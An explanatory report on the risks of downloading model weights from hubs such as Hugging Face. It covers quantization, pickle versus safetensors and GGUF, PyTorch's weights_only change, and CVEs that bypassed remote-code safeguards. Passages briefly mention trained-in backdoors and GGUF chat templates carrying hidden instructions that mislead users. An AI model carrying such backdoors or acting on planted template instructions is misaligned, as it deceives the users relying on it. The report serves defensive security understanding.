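# Default trust in downloaded model weights: practice, incidents and the cost of checking

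## What does a person inherit by downloading a model?

A machine learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model does with an input, such as a photograph to label or a question to answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model, so people share models like other large files, by uploading them to websites called hubs for others to download. The largest hub is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name.

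Most machine learning work now begins with downloading a model. Someone picks a model by name, a program fetches and loads the files, and the model is ready to use. The user did not see the model being trained and has usually never met the people who trained it, and others may have changed it since.

### One model's journey

In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the hub's autumn survey. The "27B" stands for the model's 27 billion weights, which are numbers that start out random. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next piece, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous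 number of times and occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk. A public release is a checkpoint that the developer decided to publish.

Alibaba publishes its files in a repository, a folder for a single model on the Hugging Face hub. The folder holds the weights, some settings, usually a written description, and sometimes Python code. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories as "version-controlled folders", so the hub keeps the older versions of each file. The owner can replace a file at any time without changing the repository's name.

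Suppose a small firm wants a model that reads commercial leases. It takes the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the base model, and trains them further on a few thousand leases with lawyers' notes. This further training is called fine-tuning. The firm can save a complete new set of 27 billion weights, or it can save an adapter, a much smaller file of extra weights that a program combines with the original ones. Adapters are more common. The table *hf derivatives monthly*, on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, of which 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. The family has grown since, and 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 derivatives. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so anyone who downloads one relies on the publishers of both.

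The lease model is still too big for most laptops. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. A volunteer therefore quantizes it, which means storing the weights at lower precision. In one common scheme, the volunteer's program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a scale *s* for each block. It then replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q*, from −8 to 7, for which *s* × *q* is closest to *w*. If *s* is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is stored as 3 and becomes 0.06 when the model runs. A whole number in that range needs 4 bits. The scales raise the average to 4.5 bits per weight, and the model shrinks to about 15 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy.

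Rounding changes almost every number in the file, so the user cannot compare the volunteer's file with the firm's to see whether the volunteer changed anything else. The volunteer's file also contains more than weights. Most quantized language models are distributed in a format called GGUF, which stores the weights in one file with the settings and a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

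People with no connection to the developer do most of this conversion work. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. Those 54 may be much more popular than the rest, so the counts don't establish whose files people use. Other figures suggest that intermediaries also affect what people use. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review of the hub that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute base models now "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

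Finally, the user runs the file on a laptop, probably with llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov released this program in March 2023, and Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that it made it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware. The user downloads the model by typing the name of the volunteer's repository, then starts asking it about leases. The name very likely contains "Qwen", but Alibaba did not make this file and had no part in the last two changes to the model.

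### Why people reuse weights, and how many do

People download models mainly to avoid having to train them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load model files safely, notes that engineers and companies reuse other people's models because training from scratch takes significant resources. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. Training a model with 27 billion weights on, say, ten trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 128 years on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Downloading the resulting 54-gigabyte model over a 100-megabit connection takes a little over an hour.

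People who could afford a paid service have other reasons to prefer a download. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, the freedom to modify a model, control over how it runs, and a better ratio of cost to performance. It also lists auditability, but the case for that is weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the "data recipe" that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders can inspect the weights of these models but can't fully trace what went into them.

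Hugging Face held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, about a third more than the 2.43 million at the start of the year. The November figure comes from a malware scan reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories, counting datasets and applications as well as models, according to 凤凰网.

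According to mid-year figures relayed by The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A fault in one popular repository can therefore reach a very large number of machines, and hardly anyone has looked at the files in a typical repository.

People downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to figures the company gave Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. An older, small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

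Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that these figures count requests to the hub for certain files, including automated requests, rather than people. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, so 1.55 billion downloads would average more than a hundred per user. Much of that traffic must come from programs that repeatedly fetch the same model.

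### Four things the user takes on trust

The person with the lease model on a laptop is relying on four separate things:

- **Safe opening:** loading the file does no harm to the computer.
- **Publisher:** the file comes from the person or organisation that the name suggests.
- **Integrity:** nobody altered the file between the publisher and the user.
- **Behaviour:** the model does what its description promises, and nothing else of consequence.

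These four are better treated separately than as one question of whether the model is "safe", because any one of them can fail while the other three hold, and a check on one may give no information about the rest.

A model can work well and arrive exactly as it was uploaded, yet still be unsafe to open, because some model files contain instructions that run when a program loads them. For example, a stranger could upload, under a name that imitates nobody, a model that sorts film reviews into good and bad but also copies the user's saved passwords during loading. Kellas and colleagues cite several discoveries of model files on Hugging Face that steal credentials.

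The publisher can be an impostor even when the file is good. Typosquatting, which Kellas and colleagues list among the techniques that have carried over from ordinary software, means registering a name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or so. Suppose the owner of such an account uploads a perfect copy of Alibaba's model. A user who downloads it gets a harmless file that behaves as described, but a stranger controls the repository and can swap the file later. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) includes account hijacking among its threat scenarios, in which an attacker takes over a trusted maintainer's account and publishes from the real repository. This is harder to detect than typosquatting because the account name is correct.

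Integrity means that the model the user receives is the one the publisher uploaded. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who tampers with a model at a mirror (a server that passes on copies), at a proxy or in the user's download folder, while the original repository stays clean. In their scenario the attacker inserts harmful code, so the file is also unsafe to open. Integrity can fail on its own, without an attacker, if a faulty disk on the mirror scrambles some of the weights. The file would still open safely, the publisher would be genuine, and the description would be accurate for the model the publisher uploaded, but the user would have a different model.

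The volunteer counts as the publisher of the quantized lease model. An integrity test would therefore rightly pass if the file reached the laptop unaltered, even if the volunteer had deliberately changed the model's answers before uploading it.

The person also inherits the model's behaviour. The lease firm might publish its model honestly, under its own name and in a format that holds only numbers, and the model might still miss a certain kind of break clause because the lawyers' notes missed it. A dishonest firm could get a similar result on purpose by training in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. In either case, the user sees a fluent answer with something missing. A publisher can also change what a model writes without training it. Düzgün found GGUF files that did no harm on loading but misled users through hidden instructions that the publisher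 had put in the chat template.

### Default trust and reasoned trust

Default trust means using a model without a check that could have failed. Much of what people do before adopting a model is not such a check, because it would give the same result whether or not anything was wrong. Someone who tries the lease model on three familiar leases learns that it works on those three, but a backdoor triggered by a phrase that isn't in them would leave the answers unchanged. Siddiq and colleagues observe that high download counts and a platform's reputation strengthen users' implicit trust, but a model's download count would be just as high right after a thief took over the account.

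Other steps can reveal a problem. A user can follow a link to the repository from the developer's own website and see whether it leads to the same place as the search result. A user can also compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and compare it with one the publisher posted elsewhere. The link tests the publisher and the hash tests the file's integrity, but neither tests the model's behaviour. So a careful user may well have checked two of the four things and be taking the other two on default trust.

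Trust without a check can also have good grounds. Alibaba is a large company with a reputation to lose, and many people run its models and would have reason to complain about a bad one. A user who considers this and then runs Alibaba's own file without testing it has reasoned trust. This trust is based on evidence about the publisher, which could have been unfavorable, as it would be for an account opened last week. A user who never considers whether to trust the publisher has default trust, even if the file is the same and works well.

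Reasoned trust in a publisher extends only to what that publisher made. Trust in Alibaba does not cover the lease firm's training or the volunteer's conversion, even if the model's name includes "Qwen". It also assumes that the file came from Alibaba and arrived intact, which the user must check separately. Trust can also go out of date. A program that downloads a model every night relies on a decision that somebody made once, perhaps for good reasons. Unless that person specified an exact version, the program loads whatever the repository holds that night.

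## Why can opening a model file run a program?

Some model files contain instructions, and the usual way to open these files is to carry the instructions out. People tend to expect a model to be like a photograph, which does not normally run a program when opened. Whether a model is safe to open depends on the format of its files and on the software that reads them.

### A pickle file is a list of instructions

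While a model is in use, a program holds it in memory as a collection of Python objects, such as tensors (grids of numbers) and the names of the layers they belong to. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, a step called serialization. Python includes a tool for this, pickle, which can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, uses pickle to save models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads.

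A pickle file lists the steps for building an object. In the comments of the source code, Python's developers describe it as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is a part of Python that carries out the steps in order, once each. It keeps its results on a stack, a pile where items go on and come off at the top. For the pair of numbers (1, 2), the file is ten bytes long, and the listing in Python's documentation amounts to this:

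1. Note which version of pickle the file uses.
2. Put the number 1 on the stack.
3. Put the number 2 on the stack.
4. Take both numbers off, join them into a pair, and put the pair on the stack.
5. Keep a reference to the pair in a numbered slot, in case a later step needs it.
6. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

These steps can't do any harm. But pickle has dedicated instructions only for basic objects like numbers and pairs, and a PyTorch tensor isn't one of them. The author of a new kind of object can instead name a function that rebuilds it, and the arguments to give that function. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library. Its function `read_weights_to_tensor` takes the name of a file, reads the weights in that file and returns a tensor. When a program saves a tensor, pickle writes down the name of this function and its argument. When another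 program loads the result, the pickle machine does the following:

1. It reads the function's name, imports the function from the installed library, and puts it on the stack.
2. It puts the argument on the stack.
3. It takes both off and calls the function with the argument.
4. It puts the function's result, a tensor, on the stack.

PyTorch's own files work in much the same way, except that the function receives the numbers from another part of the file, along with the tensor's shape.

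The pickle file contains the function's name but not its code, which is already on the user's computer as part of the library. A computer with Python on it has thousands of other functions, including some that delete files or start other programs. Unless someone has restricted it, Python imports whatever function the file names and doesn't check whether that function has anything to do with tensors. A file that names a harmful function is therefore as valid as one that names `read_weights_to_tensor`. The call happens during loading, so the damage can be complete before the user has used the model.

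The pickle machine itself has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but the functions it calls can have all of these. Python's developers can't remove the instruction that calls functions, because pickle needs it to restore most of the objects that people use it for. In version 2.3, they gave up "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. They explained that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis, and that no use of pickle justified the expense of one. The module's official documentation, Python's *pickle*, now opens with a warning to load only data that the user trusts.

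### Safetensors files hold numbers and labels

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format with no instructions to carry out. Suppose a file holds a single tensor named "weight", with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers (a type known as float32). The file has three parts:

- **Length (8 bytes):** the whole number 62, which is the length of the next part.
- **Header (62 bytes):** `{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`
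- **Data (16 bytes):** the four numbers, at 4 bytes each.

The whole file takes up 86 bytes, or 88 if the official library writes it, because the library adds two spaces to the header to keep the data aligned. The header is in JSON, a common text format for data. It gives the tensor's name, the type of its numbers, its shape, and its start and end positions in the data. The loader reads the length, then the header, and checks that the sizes agree. Here, 2 × 2 numbers at 4 bytes each should take up 16 bytes, and the tensor runs from position 0 to position 16. The loader then treats those 16 bytes as a grid of numbers. A publisher could write the name of a function in the header, but it would only be a label, because the loader never looks up a function by name.

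The drawback is that the file contains the weights of each layer but not the calculation that uses them, so the program must already have code for that kind of model.

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI ordered an outside audit of the safetensors library. The security company Trail of Bits carried it out, and *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. From 20 to 24 March 2023, two consultants examined the source code, including the part that connects the library to Python. They looked for ways to make the library run code or crash. They also assessed whether it validated files strictly enough and whether the format was described precisely enough for different programs to read a file the same way. They ran automated analysis tools and used randomly generated tensors to check that saving and loading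 returned the same data.

The auditors reported ten findings and rated none of them high in severity. They rated three medium, three low and three informational, and left one unrated. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found "no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution".

Trail of Bits' most notable finding was that the safetensors library did not check whether a file ended where its last tensor ended. Someone could append a second file in another format, so that one program would load the safetensors model and another would load a different model from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, Trail of Bits made its report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive containing four example files. The library now rejects files with extra data.

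The finding without a rating concerned a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened the original pickle file without restrictions, so a user who converted a suspicious model to make it safe could run the code they wanted to avoid. Hugging Face added a warning and made the script ask for confirmation. When Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes in April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It had to leave the remaining one, about empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

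This is good evidence that safetensors does what its designers intended, although two people spent only a week examining one version of one library. Other programs read the format with their own code, and Dahlgren and colleagues found that these programs could interpret the same file differently. If a header lists the same tensor twice, the official library rejects the file, while Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry without reporting an error. The auditors recommended dropping JSON from the next version of the format for this reason.

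### GGUF files add settings and a script

The user downloads the lease model as a GGUF file, which begins with a short identifier and a set of named settings. These include the model's vocabulary and the name of its architecture (the general design of the network). A list of tensors follows, with their shapes and positions, and then the numbers themselves. To load the file, llama.cpp looks up the architecture's name among the designs it supports and uses its own code for that design. If it doesn't support the design, it stops. Like a safetensors file, a GGUF file can't specify an arbitrary function for the loader to call.

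The chat template in the settings is different because it is a small program. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a language for filling in text that web developers also use to build pages. A typical template loops over the messages in a conversation and puts a marker before each one to show whether the user or the model wrote it. The software runs the template after loading, each time it prepares a conversation for the model.

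A template normally produces only text, so a malicious one can affect what the model reads and writes but not the computer. The hidden instructions that Düzgün found in GGUF files worked this way. But a template can do more if the software runs it without restrictions, because Jinja can give access to Python's functions. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, fixed such a flaw (listed as CVE-2024-34359 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities).

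GGUF files can also contain bytes that the loader never reads. The format leaves small gaps so that each tensor starts at a convenient position, and a loader that finds tensors by position doesn't need to read anything after the last one. Someone could store a harmful program in those unread bytes, but loading the model wouldn't start it. Another program already running on the computer would have to extract it first.

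### Formats that rebuild a whole model

Keras, a neural network library often used with Google's TensorFlow, saves a model's structure along with its weights. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive, and the `config.json` file inside it lists the model's layers. An entry might have the name "Dense", Keras's ordinary fully connected layer, and a setting of 10 for the number of outputs. To load the model, Keras finds the Python code for "Dense" and uses it to create a layer with 10 outputs. Although `config.json` is plain JSON, the loader uses the names in it to choose which code to run, as the pickle machine does.

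Keras also has a Lambda layer, which can hold a developer's own Python function. Saving the model stores the function's compiled code in the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this code can run when someone loads the model. The `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default, makes Keras refuse to load such layers. Keras's older format, HDF5, can also hold Lambda layers.

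Digregorio and colleagues compare several other formats that can hold a complete model. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library, also uses JSON. It lists any unfamiliar types of object in a file and won't load them until the user approves them. ONNX describes a model as a network of operations from a predefined set, so a file is unlikely to be able to run other code. Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure solution" but recommend it only for running models, not for training them further. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also describes a network of operations, but some of these can read files or send messages over the internet. A harmful SavedModel can therefore stay inactive until someone uses it. TensorFlow's developers advise against loading untrusted SavedModels.

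### Code that arrives beside the weights

The publisher of a new kind of model sometimes writes code that the user's software doesn't have yet, and can put it in the model's repository as ordinary Python files, known as remote code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, downloads and runs these files if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to True. The setting is False by default. According to Penligent, a security company, the Transformers documentation advises users to change it only for trusted repositories whose code they have read.

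Once the user allows it, the code can do whatever the user's account can do, both during loading and whenever the model runs. This is true whatever format the weights are in, because the code is in a separate file. Reading the code protects the user only for the version they read. PyTorch has a similar function, `torch.hub.load`, which downloads a repository from GitHub and runs the model-loading code in it.

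The table shows what each format permits when the loading software works as intended.

| Format | Contents | What can act during loading | What can act later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (`.pt`, `.pth`, `.pkl`, many `.bin`) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Any function on the computer | The rebuilt objects |
| Safetensors | Labels and numbers | Nothing | Nothing beyond the model's output |
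| GGUF | Settings, chat template, numbers | Nothing | The chat template |
| Keras (`.keras`) | List of layers, weights, sometimes Lambda functions | Layers that Keras recognises, and Lambda functions if `safe_mode` is off | The same layers and functions |
| Skops | Description of Python objects | Types that Skops or the user trusts | The rebuilt objects |
| ONNX | Network of predefined operations | Nothing | Those operations |
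| SavedModel | Network of TensorFlow operations | Set-up operations | All its operations, including access to files |
| Remote code | Python files | Everything in them, with the user's permission | The same |

### Restricted loading

Millions of pickle files are already in circulation, and a user may want to open one without giving it full access to the computer. Python's documentation describes how a programmer can replace the step that looks up each function or class a file refers to with one that checks the name against a list. PyTorch provides such a loader through the setting `weights_only=True`, which became the default in version 2.6. The loader accepts the functions that rebuild tensors, along with some basic types, and rejects everything else.

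The restricted loader can reject legitimate models, because some need functions that aren't on its list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickle files. The loader would have rejected at least one model in 219 of them (15.4%). People downloaded from those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The rejected files used 36 different functions and classes, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy. A user can add names to the list, but then has to judge whether each one is safe, and a mistake could let a malicious file run code.

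Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make that judgment automatically. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions that library's models need during loading, and permits only those. In their tests it stopped all 84 malicious models, loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, and added less than 3% to the loading time. An attacker could still try to cause harm by combining permitted functions, but this is harder than when a model file can call any function.

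Restricted loading also depends on the loader having no flaws. In PyTorch, Ji'an Zhou discovered that a file could run commands on the user's computer even with `weights_only=True`. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), dated 18 April 2025, lists this flaw as CVE-2025-32434 and rates it "critical". Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which was present in every earlier version. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's security documentation treated the setting as safe, so the people at risk included those who had followed its advice.

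A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory while the restricted loader was reading it, and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. A better list of permitted functions would not necessarily have helped, because the fault was in the program that reads the file. A loader for a data-only format can have the same kind of fault, particularly if it is written in a language like C++, which leaves much of the memory checking to the programmer.

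### Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues manually reviewed the source code of Keras and Skops and found six flaws that let a file run an attacker's code. Five did so when a user loaded the file, and one did so when Skops prepared a description of it.

Three of the flaws were in Keras. A model file's list of layers could name functions from outside Keras, and the library would run them without checking that they were layers (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 restricted the names to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues then showed that functions inside Keras could be used to switch off `safe_mode` during loading (CVE-2025-9906), and Keras added stricter checks and blocked several of those functions. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported a related flaw that let a model download files (CVE-2025-8747).

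The last Keras flaw (CVE-2025-9905) was simpler. Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` when loading old HDF5 files and gave no warning. Google's security team, which coordinates such reports for Keras, declined to treat this as something to fix. It told the researchers that it no longer considered `safe_mode` reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers still thought the flaw worth fixing, and version 3.11.3 applies the setting to old files too.

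Two of the flaws in Skops undermined the step in which the user approves unfamiliar types. The names that Skops checked and showed to the user did not fully determine what it then ran, so approving something harmless could let in something else (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413). Version 0.12.0 fixed both. The remaining flaw was in the feature that creates a description page for a model. If the model file was not a genuine Skops archive, this feature opened it with a pickle-based loader without warning the user (CVE-2025-54886). Since version 0.13.0, it does so only with the user's explicit permission.

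### Repositories that ran code without permission

In 2026 researchers reported several ways around `trust_remote_code`. The most widespread was in Transformers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes how a value in a repository's settings file could make the library download and run Python code from a second repository, even though the user had never agreed to remote code. The user would have seen nothing unusual on the screen. Version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw.

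It is hard to know how many people were at risk. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers who found the flaw counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. Automated downloads probably inflate that count, as they do for models. The attack also worked only if the user had installed kernels, an optional package common on machines with graphics processors. Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. GitLab lists all versions before 5.3.0, while *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

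A news article reposted on longform.social says version 5.3.0 was released on 3 March and describes the fix as silent. GitLab's advisory followed on 26 May. If the article is right, the fix was available for twelve weeks before users had a public reason to install it quickly. The article also reports that vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations.

Another flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. Even when a user explicitly refused remote code, one step of the loading process followed the repository's settings file instead, so the publisher could override the refusal. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists version 5.5.0 as the first with a fix.

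The security company Zafran found similar problems in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the three CVEs all arose because the library checked for remote code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case (CVE-2026-45804), the repository could change in the fraction of a second between the two. The others (CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-44513) involved code that the loader would run but the check overlooked, or ways of loading a model that skipped the check. Zafran reported the first problems on 19 March, and Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

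That repair would have worked for several of the other flaws. Skops checked one name and used another, and the LightGlue loader asked the user a question but took the answer from somewhere else. Such a safeguard works only if it examines exactly what the loader is about to run, on every route the loader can use to run it. Libraries that support many kinds of model have many such routes, and each new feature adds more.

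### How much safety a format can provide

Safetensors removes the risk that a weights file will make the loader call a function of the publisher's choosing. Other files in the repository can still be dangerous. The attack in CVE-2026-4372 needed only a settings file, so insisting on safetensors weights would not have prevented it. The loader could also have a memory-handling fault, although this is less likely for safetensors than for most formats. The library is written in Rust, which is designed to prevent such faults, and Dahlgren and colleagues found that the core library never bypasses Rust's protections.

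If a format can rebuild a whole model, the file has to specify what the loader builds, and the danger grows with the range of things it can specify. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, can save a model as JSON without much risk because the library already defines the structure and the file only fills in the details. An ONNX file can specify more, but only from a fixed set of operations. Keras and Skops can rebuild many kinds of Python object. They also store their descriptions as JSON, which contains no code of its own, but Digregorio and colleagues conclude that this does not make them safe, because safety depends on how strictly the loader checks what it builds. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode for loading them in Python wasn't really possible.

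Someone who opens a Keras or Skops file from a stranger is therefore trusting the loader to interpret it safely, and needs a recent version. Keras 3.8 has a `safe_mode` setting but none of the repairs described above. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9, people still downloaded versions from 2023 more than most newer ones.

When weights and code are separate, a user can get the code from a well-known library instead of from the publisher of the weights. This works for the lease model because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its structure, so software that can run Qwen3.8-27B can also run the lease firm's version. The publisher of a model with a new structure has to supply code for it, and anyone who wants to use the model before the libraries support it has to run that code.

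## Why do library maintainers keep unsafe loading available?

Maintainers of machine learning libraries keep unsafe loading mainly because many existing model files won't open without it. They also tend to think users are responsible for choosing which files to load. PyTorch is the best-documented case. Its function for opening saved models, `torch.load`, has had a restricted mode since 2022, but the developers took 27 months to make that mode the default, and users can still turn it off.

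### How PyTorch changed its default

`torch.load` originally loaded every file with Python's pickle module, which calls whatever functions the file names. PyTorch 1.13, announced on 28 October 2022, added a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* describes it as a response to pickle's security problem. The mode initially permitted only numbers, text, simple containers such as lists, and PyTorch's own tensors and parameters. The developers left it off by default, so programmers had to request it in each call or set an environment variable (a setting outside the program) that turned it on everywhere.

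An option like this protects only people who already know about the danger, so starting in version 2.4, PyTorch warned users when their programs relied on the old default. The warning, added in *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)*, said that a malicious file could run code during loading and that a future release would change the default for `weights_only` to `True`.

The warning also reached people who had not written the code that caused it. In *CBCTToothSegmentation*, a forum thread about an add-on for the medical imaging program Slicer, a user pasted the warning and asked which file to fix. In *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user of OpenAI's speech recognition model reported with concern that it appeared at every installation. Changing the setting was up to the developers of the add-on and of Whisper.

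*BC-Breaking Change*, a November 2024 post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced that the new default for `torch.load` was in the nightly test builds. The developer called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe", cited an attack at ByteDance that involved tampered checkpoints, and expected the new default to "incrementally improve the safety" of `torch.load`. Most users got the change with version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025. PyTorch (2025) warned that the change would break existing code.

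The new default affects how PyTorch reads files, but `torch.save` still writes pickle files by default, so its users keep creating more of them. The new loading default also doesn't apply if a program supplies its own pickle module or sets `weights_only=False`. The documentation for PyTorch 2.14 still describes options that work only with the restriction off.

### What the new default broke

PyTorch users commonly save either a state dict, which is a table that matches the name of each set of weights to its numbers, or the whole model as a Python object, which includes references to the classes that define it. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the official guide to saving and loading, recommends state dicts because they cause fewer compatibility problems.

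State dicts that contain only ordinary tensors still load under the new default, but whole models fail to load. Files with NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor can load once the user approves the functions and classes they need.

When `torch.load` rejects a file, the error message lists two remedies, both recommended only for files from a source the user trusts. The user can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed, but it can result in arbitrary code execution", or keep the restriction and approve the names that the file requires. The first takes a single edit, but the second can take several attempts because PyTorch's tool for listing unapproved names doesn't run the file and can miss types that appear only during loading.

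Many projects took the first remedy or received proposals to do so. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 proposed turning the restriction off for Bark, a model that generates speech, and quoted the error message, including its warning about code execution. vviitani-amd proposed the same for fairseq, a library for training text and speech models, so that the code would keep working as before. In *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, maintainers of the Nix software collection changed their packaged copy of torchsnapshot, a third-party library, to load without the restriction.

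A user of FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in images, also suggested `weights_only=False`. The user considered this safe because the checkpoint came from the official release. That is reasonable for one file, but the proposed edit was inside `torch_safe_load`, a general function that opens any file a program passes to it, so it would have removed the restriction for strangers' files too.

Kellas and colleagues found that the loading function in flair, a text analysis library, explicitly disables restricted loading. They attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users. One flair model, which finds names of people and places in English text, had more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its contents as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reviewing its pickle instructions and the library's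 source code by hand.

Other projects used the restricted mode. ONNX Runtime, a program for running models in the ONNX format, switched some of its calls to this mode in *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)*. *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls (#28421)* later switched two calls that the first change had missed. If the user's version of PyTorch is too old to support `weights_only`, ONNX Runtime falls back to ordinary loading.

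DeePMD-kit uses neural networks to simulate molecules. Its developers began preparing for restricted loading before PyTorch made it the default. In September 2024, njzjz (2024) found that the restricted loader rejected the project's checkpoints because the learning rate, a training setting, was stored as a NumPy value, which the developer had not expected. The developers decided to fix how the software saved checkpoints first and restrict how it loaded them later, so that users would already have some files the stricter loader could open when it arrived.

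A single codebase can contain both responses. One change to Coqui, a speech synthesis library, adds `weights_only=True` to several calls that load parts of particular models. In a copy of the same code, a two-line patch, *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025), later set `weights_only=False` in the library's general loading function for compatibility with PyTorch 2.6.

A library that chooses neither setting leaves the result to the user's version of PyTorch. A malicious file can run code under version 2.5, while under version 2.6 the library may be unable to open models it saved itself. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, responded to the warning by stating its choice in each call (*Add explicit parameters for torch.load (#6751)*). Either choice prevents a later change of default from altering the library's behaviour.

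### Whose job is it to judge a file?

Security policies generally make users responsible for loading models safely. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It advises people to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. It also says that the risks described in this part of the policy do not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch, so if someone turns off the loading restriction and opens a malicious file, PyTorch has worked as its developers intended.

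The policy forbids loading an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`, while the guide to saving and loading recommends that setting for old files that contain whole models. To follow both, a user must know which old files to trust.

TensorFlow has a similar policy and also describes its models as programs. Its developers do not treat a problem as a vulnerability if it arises only from uses they discourage, such as running an untrusted model. They treat memory corruption in TensorFlow's operations as a security issue only if an attacker could exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. They advise services where customers share models to isolate each model, because "there are no good ways to detect malicious models". NVIDIA says the security of Model Optimizer, a tool that compresses models, depends on how users choose their files, check them and protect the computer.

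These policies are defensible because a library's developers can't know whether a file came from a colleague or a stranger, and they can't promise that a format designed to call functions will call only harmless ones. If they treated every malicious pickle as a bug in the library, they could fix it only by breaking the format.

However, the policies rely on users to make a judgment that most have no practical way to make. A flair user who wanted to follow PyTorch's advice would have to repeat the review that Kellas and colleagues did, or set up a sandbox. Developers also decide how easily a user can make a mistake. Havrilla, Householder and colleagues advise developers of machine learning frameworks in general to avoid formats like pickle altogether. If a format has to include code, they recommend restricting what the code can do, for example by permitting only a safe subset of the language.

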